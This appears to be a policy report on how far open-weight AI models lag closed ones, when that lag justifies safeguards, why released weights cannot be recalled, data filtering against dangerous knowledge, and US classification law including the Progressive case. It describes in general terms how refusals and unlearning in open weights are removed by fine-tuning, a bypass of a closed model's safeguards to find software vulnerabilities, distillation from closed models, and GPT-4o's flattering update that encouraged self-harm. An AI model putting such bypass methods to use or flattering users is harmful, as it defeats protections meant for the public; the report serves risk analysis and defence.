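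lag = date of the first open model to reach the score − date of the first closed model to reach it.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

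The lag measures how old a closed model is when an open one matches it, not how far ahead the best closed model is by then. For example, Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 appeared. Rankings can also change within weeks. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models.

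### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated an average lag of four months since the start of 2026.

For the newer figure, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

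This rule favors open models because they can count as having caught up even with a slightly lower score. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, so Kimi K2.6 could still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

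The measured gap between the best open and closed models averaged 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. This fits a lag of six months better than one of four. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six months of progress is 7 points and four months is about 5.

Which lag to use depends on the decision. Someone protecting a hospital's computers should prepare for the earliest date an open model might catch up, so four months is the prudent figure. A developer that wants to drop a safeguard because an equally capable model is already public should wait until the open model has clearly caught up, which takes longer.

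In 2024, Epoch estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year, largely because GPT-4 had stayed ahead for so long. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual machine-learning problems, reports that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, doing so with Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The next major advance spread faster. OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which the same analysis describes as the first really capable open reasoning model.

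Faster catch-up cannot fully explain the three-month average, because that average also covers 2023 and 2024. If no open model had matched GPT-4 until Meta's did, 16 months after GPT-4's release, that wait alone would have brought the average for the whole period to nearly four months. Under its newer method, Epoch must therefore have counted an earlier open model as having caught up.

### Tests by government institutes

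The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests of open models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

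On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. UK AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking in its time, so V4 Pro's lag in long attacks was greater than the headline range suggests. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

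UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It adds that the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

In May CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI estimates models' general ability and the difficulty of tasks together, much as examiners can do with students and exam questions. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

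In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The hacking result agrees with UK AISI's result on short tasks.

Newer results show little sign that open models are still closing the gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 exercises on Chrome browser flaws, the best American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in about 20, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the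 best open model on its index of hacking ability.

| Assessor | Date | Open models | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
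| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may now be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing closed developers' new defences against copying and tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Mozilla had estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind. The nine-month figure is a projection for Chinese models only, and the lag for open models in general would grow less if American companies released strong ones, as Meta did in October.

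### What the scores can miss

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was level with closed models only two months older, but CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, put the lag at eight months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also thinks its own estimate may be too low because of such tuning.

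Some errors make open models look worse than they are. Researchers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

An average can also hide large differences between skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% on advanced school mathematics problems, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The lag that matters for a marginal risk decision is in the skill that limits attackers. None of the estimates in the table measures how far open models trail in helping novices with laboratory biology, the subject of the largest uplift trials.

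Who can use a model that has caught up depends on how much it costs to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Those prices are for hosted services, whose operators could notice misuse. An attacker who wanted to avoid that would have to run the model privately, which CAISI did using data-centre chips. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Attackers who can pay for data-centre chips may therefore get a capability several months before everyone else.

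Unreleased models make the true gap wider than the measured one. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and leading developers do not always release their best models. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August, the measured lag is four months. But the company had the capability for seven months before it became openly available.

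### Why open models catch up

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls as computing gets cheaper and researchers find more efficient algorithms. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two results of this. The "access effect" is that more organisations can afford to train a model with a given capability. The "performance effect" is that every organisation gets a better model for the same money. Because the biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, they can stay ahead even as capabilities spread widely.

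A simple model shows how the two effects produce a lag. Suppose the leader always spends K times as much on training as the follower, both budgets stay constant, and the same money buys g times as much effective computing each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

log K ÷ log g years.

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and efficiency improves fourfold a year, the follower lags by about 20 months. By the time the follower reaches the leader's current capabilities, the leader has had another 20 months to advance.

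The measured lags are much shorter, despite a large difference in training compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index. Even if efficiency improved fourfold each year, the compute needed would have fallen only by about half in that time. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the figure would have to be far too high for general efficiency gains to explain the whole difference. Kimi K2.5's score may overstate its capabilities, and Moonshot may have learned from its competitors.

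Some of that learning is open to everyone. DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained R1, and other developers could use the same methods. They can also build on released weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text. Z.ai did this with its own model, but anyone with enough computing power could start from GLM-5.2's published weights.

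Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions, without having to discover how to produce such answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, and called the activity "malicious and targeted". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. Several leading Chinese companies dispute this, according to Tom's Hardware, and how much distillation contributes remains uncertain.

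Distillation may also help explain why open models catch up unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. Closed models may refuse so many requests for attack code that a developer copying them would have few good examples to train on.

### How long the lag supports a safeguard

If the baseline includes open models, a marginal risk criterion supports a safeguard on a closed model for roughly as long as open models lag behind it. Suppose a developer releases a model in January with filters against misuse. An open model matches it in May if the lag is four months, or in September if it is eight, and from then on the filters no longer reduce the measured marginal risk. If the criterion allows a positive margin of added risk, this happens sooner, because the open model only has to come close.

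A developer that relied on the wrong estimate could remove its safeguards months too early. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro had matched GPT-5.4 by April 2026, so OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.4's protections were already redundant. GPT-5.4 was released in March, so if CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is right and the lag holds steady, no open-weight model would match it until about November.

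A longer lag also lets a temporary safeguard prevent more harm. If unrestricted access to a model would add 0.2 percentage points a year to the risk of a catastrophic attack, blocking that access for four months avoids about 0.07 points of risk, and blocking it for eight months avoids about 0.13.

A lag slows baseline drift only while it is growing. If the frontier gains 14 index points a year and open models stay four months behind, or nine, the best open model also gains 14 points a year. If the lag grows from four months to nine and then holds steady, each new capability reaches open models five months later than it would have, but the baseline again rises as fast as before.

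Those months can still be valuable. UK AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. Browser makers, for instance, could shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Open developers can also add a little time. Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

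Calculations that assume a fixed lag understate how much closed developers can influence it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and some companies now hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy. If such measures work, removing them because open models are catching up would help those models catch up sooner. A leading developer could also eliminate the lag for its newest capabilities by publishing the weights.

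## Why a public release cannot be taken back, and what can still lower the risk

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can do little about it, as Meta found in 2023 when its LLaMA language models leaked. On 24 February, Meta offered the models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the full set on the message board 4chan.

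The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that various such links were soon circulating, and that someone had proposed adding one to Meta's own GitHub page. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for the copies to be removed.

Removal requests can reach many copies at once. After Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March, GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, or project pages. But eleven weeks later, two senators still complained in a letter (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023) about the model's "unrestrained availability". Taking pages off GitHub did not affect the BitTorrent links or the copies that people had already saved.

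Most developers of open-weight models would have even less power than Meta to remove copies. Meta could object that people were sharing LLaMA without permission, but a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has already given permission. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

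They also note that a developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer offering it. A skilled group would still find a copy, but someone who would have used the most convenient download might give up. The maximum capability available to the public would stay the same, although fewer people might obtain it.

### Why safeguards inside open weights come off

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filters that a closed service would use, and can train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did when they tested gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. An attacker can therefore remove the wrapper with much less training than it would take to teach the model those abilities.

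Methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have the same weakness. Researchers have repeatedly undone them within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Users can even undo them by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

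### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning the knowledge at all. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training documents. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text.

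The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests, but no better than chance on one type of question about biological threats. The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods could withstand.

The attack still took little computing power, about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run more. They suspect that an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text than computing power. The fairly harmless text they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

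Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing facts. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. Such an attack may give little uplift, since a person who can find the right passage could also read it. The tests covered multiple-choice knowledge in small models, so they do not show how well filtering would limit a leading model's help with laboratory work.

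More recent methods are more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the training compute to match their largest filtered model on medical text, compared with about one 30th when whole documents were filtered. Restoring the medical knowledge after the word-and-phrase filtering took 13 times as much text as restoring it after a leading method of making finished models forget. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, in which developers concentrate the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network during training and then erase that part.

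In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. To match an unfiltered model's performance on medical articles, an attacker then had to train a one-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. But this was only 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model, and every defence they tested eventually failed.

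The 2.09 million tokens in this study and the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study are not directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well smaller models predicted medical text, which a model may learn to do partly by picking up its style. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a problem across the field, because researchers use different attacks and measures of success.

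How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. They suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from cyberdefence.

A developer has to filter the data before training, so filtering can keep the next release from raising the baseline but cannot lower a baseline that earlier models have already raised. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already public, a developer could also argue that skipping the filter adds no marginal risk.

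### Closed models as a reversible baseline

A company that runs a closed model on its own service can change it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done if users had been running downloaded copies.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyberdefence partners. Three days later the United States government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*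 (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after nearly three weeks without it. Anthropic reports that a new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware also reported the suspension and the new filter.

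The suspension did not remove the ability that had caused concern. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes open-weight models. Anthropic used this comparison to argue that the bypass was minor, which is a marginal risk argument with a rolling baseline. It has also proposed rating such bypasses partly by how much they let a user do beyond what widely available tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. On that measure, a bypass would look less serious as public models improved, even if the capability it unlocked stayed just as dangerous.

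Suspending access also cannot recover attack code that users have already obtained, or answers that a competitor has collected for distillation. A developer can fully withdraw a closed model only while it keeps the weights secure.

A rival can still fix or withdraw a closed model, so it is a less permanent baseline than an open-weight one. OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whether or not that developer could still withdraw it. Suppose the best open-weight model gives attackers a capability score of 45, and a rival's poorly protected closed model gives them 60. A second developer has an equally capable closed model and removes its protections, citing the rival. A month later, the rival repairs its safeguards. That would have returned attackers to 45, but they can still get 60 from the second developer. If the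 second developer had published its weights instead, nobody could bring the level back down.

Two closed developers could also keep each other's standards low. If each has relaxed its safeguards because of the other, each can cite the other as a reason not to restore them, even though either could do so quickly. A rival's closed model justifies at most a temporary concession that the developer will reverse when the rival's safeguards improve, so it is a poor reason to publish weights.

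### Lowering the risk while the capability stays public

The harm people can do with a public AI capability may fall, even though the capability itself does not. For example, a model's ability to exploit a flaw is no use against computers whose owners have repaired that flaw. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines "societal adaptation" as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In the earlier example of six releases, the risk of a catastrophic attack rose from 1.0% to 2.0% a year. If better screening and detection stopped half of those attacks, the risk would return to 1.0% with every model still in circulation. Under a rolling baseline, though, the next six releases could raise it to 2.0% again.

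Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that adaptation is a better goal than trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Any given level of performance soon becomes much cheaper to match. Controls on the largest computing clusters can therefore limit who builds the most advanced systems, but they cannot keep people from building models that reach a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

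Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It attributes what success they have had to the weapons' dependence on enriched uranium.

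Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. They could also help critical infrastructure operators prepare for AI-driven attacks, and build the best models' abilities into defensive software. Toner offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. Better forecasts, which Toner says uplift trials can help provide, also let defenders start earlier.

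Most estimates put open models four to eight months behind leading models, which is long enough for some defences but not for others. Software defenders can probably do more in that time. They can use a leading model to look for flaws in a program, test a repair the same day and send it to millions of machines at almost no extra cost. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to deliver it, and a disease can spread in the meantime. But a biological attacker needs physical materials, and suppliers can check who is ordering them.

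Software defence can be slow too. Hospitals and utilities may depend on old systems they cannot easily take offline. Toner accepts that operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely difficult to change their practices. She also warns that someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might give defenders little or no warning. She does not expect adaptation to be enough if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together. She does not extend her argument to loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

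### An estimate of the deaths from open release

Marginal comparisons rarely include a figure for total harm. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives one in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimates that open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The baseline is a world in which no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards. His estimate is an average over possible outcomes, so there might be no deaths in most years and tens of millions in a rare one.

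Greenblatt reasons that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. He does not set out the full calculation, but he expects much of the harm to come from extreme cases, including early attacks that inspire imitators. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. One reader calculated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 have killed the equivalent of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted to today's population, so the models would add about 4%.

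Greenblatt values each life at between $1 million and $10 million, which puts the annual cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since people could use the same model through a closed service. He still concludes that the benefits probably exceed the costs, because he thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will take control from humans, and open weights may help outside researchers prevent this by letting them retrain models and study how they work. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

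This conclusion depends on a very small effect. There are about 8.2 billion people, so 100,000 deaths equal a change of 0.0012 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies. If that chance were 20%, open release would offset a year's deaths by reducing it to 19.9988%. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even be confident of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he considers probably harmful. If that harm slightly exceeded the benefit to safety research, open release would increase both kinds of risk.

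He does not advocate such releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them. He expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can either substantially accelerate AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or survive and copy themselves without human help. The benefits would also be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

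Greenblatt compares the world with one that has no open models of this kind, so his estimate would not shrink as more of them appeared. Under a rolling baseline, the first release would account for most of the expected deaths and later releases of similar models for very few. The expected deaths would continue each year under either baseline, because nobody could withdraw the models.

Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third of its level. He thinks that thorough screening of DNA orders and customers' identities could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability, though not once AI can substantially help with advanced weapons research. If the risk otherwise stayed constant, his estimate would imply a million expected deaths over ten years. Screening that prevented 60% of deaths once in place would reduce the total to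 400,000 if it began before the release, or to 580,000 if it began three years after.

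## Classification law and information that is already public

Long before anyone published model weights, the United States government dealt with information it could not take back. It classifies information under two main sets of rules, one for nuclear weapons and related technology and one for most other national security information. Under both, information can remain classified after it has become easy to find. Export control law is closer to a rolling baseline, because it generally stops controlling technology once someone has published it.

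### Secret from the moment of creation

Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information starts out secret. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic energy information was "born classified" within the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Officials gave little thought to principles for releasing it until around the end of the war. Congress kept the strict controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which named the protected information Restricted Data.

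Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018, last amended in July 2026), require officials to presume that new information within this definition is secret until the department's classification director decides. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can even classify information that private people produced without a government contract, but must then publish a notice, which need not give details.

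The definition covers much more than the government keeps secret. Officials presume that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. For new information, the director weighs seven criteria, including whether it would help adversaries or terrorists and whether publication would benefit public debate. Another criterion is whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. Officials use the same criteria for declassification. Public availability therefore counts in favour of release but is not decisive, and the information's status does not change until an official makes a decision.

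### Whether the government can restore secrecy

Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, officials must declassify Restricted Data that they could publish without undue risk. The statute provides no way to make declassified information Restricted Data again. Since 2013, the government has been able to return some weapons design information to that category, but only if it had moved the information to a less strict class of secrets rather than declassifying it for publication.

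Even after the government has declassified a subject, the director can classify new information in it, unless that information has spread widely in open literature. Officials can also correct the marking on a document that someone wrongly marked as unclassified, which lets the government argue that it never declassified the information and that a clerk merely mislabelled the document.

President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set the rules for other national security information, and ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the classification system, was still applying them in August 2026. Under the order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. If the government itself has declassified and released information, it can classify it again only under these conditions:

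- The head of the agency must personally approve the step in writing, document by document, as necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security.
- The agency must be able to recover the information reasonably, without drawing undue attention to it.
- The agency must promptly report the step to the National Security Advisor and the director of ISOO.
- If the National Archives holds the document and the public has been able to use it, the head of the agency must notify the Archivist, who suspends access until the director of ISOO approves the step.

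The recovery condition is the most relevant to AI. An agency might meet it if three researchers had copied a file in a reading room, but probably not if thousands of people had downloaded it, so open weights would almost always fail the condition.

The condition applies only to releases that the government authorised. A leaked report can stay classified even when a million computers hold a copy, but an officially released report that has spread as widely can't be reclassified. Meta's legal objection to copies of LLaMA rested on the same distinction between authorised and unauthorised release.

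| | Restricted Data | Other national security information |
|---|---|---|
| How secrecy begins | When the information comes into existence | When an official classifies it |
| Information from private sources | Can be secret | Can be secret only if the government owns or controls it |
| Time limit | None | Usually 25 years at most |
| After a leak | Stays secret | Stays secret |
| After an authorised release | The statute provides no way back | Can become secret again if, among other things, the agency can recover it |

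A fixed rule of this kind is less stable when it rests on an executive order, which a president can replace, than on a statute such as the Atomic Energy Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* describes how successive orders narrowed official secrecy from 1953 to 1978, before President Reagan's 1982 order widened it again. Critics of that order objected, among other things, that it allowed reclassification.

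### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine said the information was already public. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote the article, had no access to secret documents and relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of an important debate.

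On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day the federal judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) temporarily barred publication. After a hearing on 26 March he proposed that five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, try to settle what to cut. The two sides did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which would keep the article unpublished until the court decided the case. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

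Warren accepted that the article was not a construction manual. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes advanced industry and many skilled people. But he found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner. The magazine argued that the information was easy to obtain. Warren answered that only five countries had the weapon, about 26 years after the first American test. The magazine also argued that other countries would eventually get it anyway, and he replied that a delay can be very important.

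Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected by a later court, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. In 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited publication.

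His argument about irreversible harm resembles the argument for caution with open weights. It is a good reason to require less certainty before delaying a release, but it doesn't show that a delay will work. That depends on what other people can find and publish.

The government's position weakened in May, when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs. The government said staff had declassified the material by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and in June he refused.

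Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case, wrote a long letter about hydrogen bombs to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, which was not bound by the injunction against *The Progressive*, printed it on 16 September. The government abandoned its case the next day, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). According to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the magazine published Morland's article in November.

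The restraint lasted about six months. It is hard to know whether the delay or the later publication affected the spread of nuclear weapons, since a country that saved time by reading the article would have had no reason to announce it. Parker writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but no higher court ruled on its reasoning.

The government gave up the injunction because it no longer served a purpose once others had published the information. Publication changed what the government tried to enforce, but it did not declassify the information.

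### Whether combining public facts creates new danger

Morland's lawyers argued that the article contained only information that any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government conceded that some of the information was public but said that much was not. It also argued that public availability did not decide the question. In its view, the court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the article, which would present certain concepts together for the first time.

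Warren agreed with the government on both points. He found that some important concepts in the article were not public, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who had himself written publicly about the hydrogen bomb. He also found that, where the facts were public but scattered, the article gave a more complete and accurate account than anything in print. Morland had needed expertise to tell which facts mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. The documents at Los Alamos cast doubt mainly on the finding that the concepts were not public, because putting the facts together could have helped even if every one of them was already in a library.

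The effect of a compilation can depend heavily on the reader. Suppose an account requires ten facts scattered through a large literature. A novice has an 80% chance of recognising each one as relevant, and an expert has a 98% chance. If these chances are independent, the novice assembles the full set with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the expert with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A published compilation gives both of them all ten facts, so it raises the chance of having the full set by about 89 percentage points for the novice and 18 for the expert, without revealing anything new.

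The magazine's best reply is that people who need this help are usually the least able to use it. A government with enough scientists and factories to build a hydrogen bomb should also have people who can search a library. The reply is strong for a weapon that requires a large industry, though Warren thought even capable scientists could lose time by missing something basic. He cited French physicists of the late 1930s whose oversight about chain reactions went unnoticed for about a year. The reply is weaker for a harm that one person can cause with ordinary equipment once the instructions are clear.

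The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, expected the problem to spread beyond nuclear weapons. According to Warren, it suggested that research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

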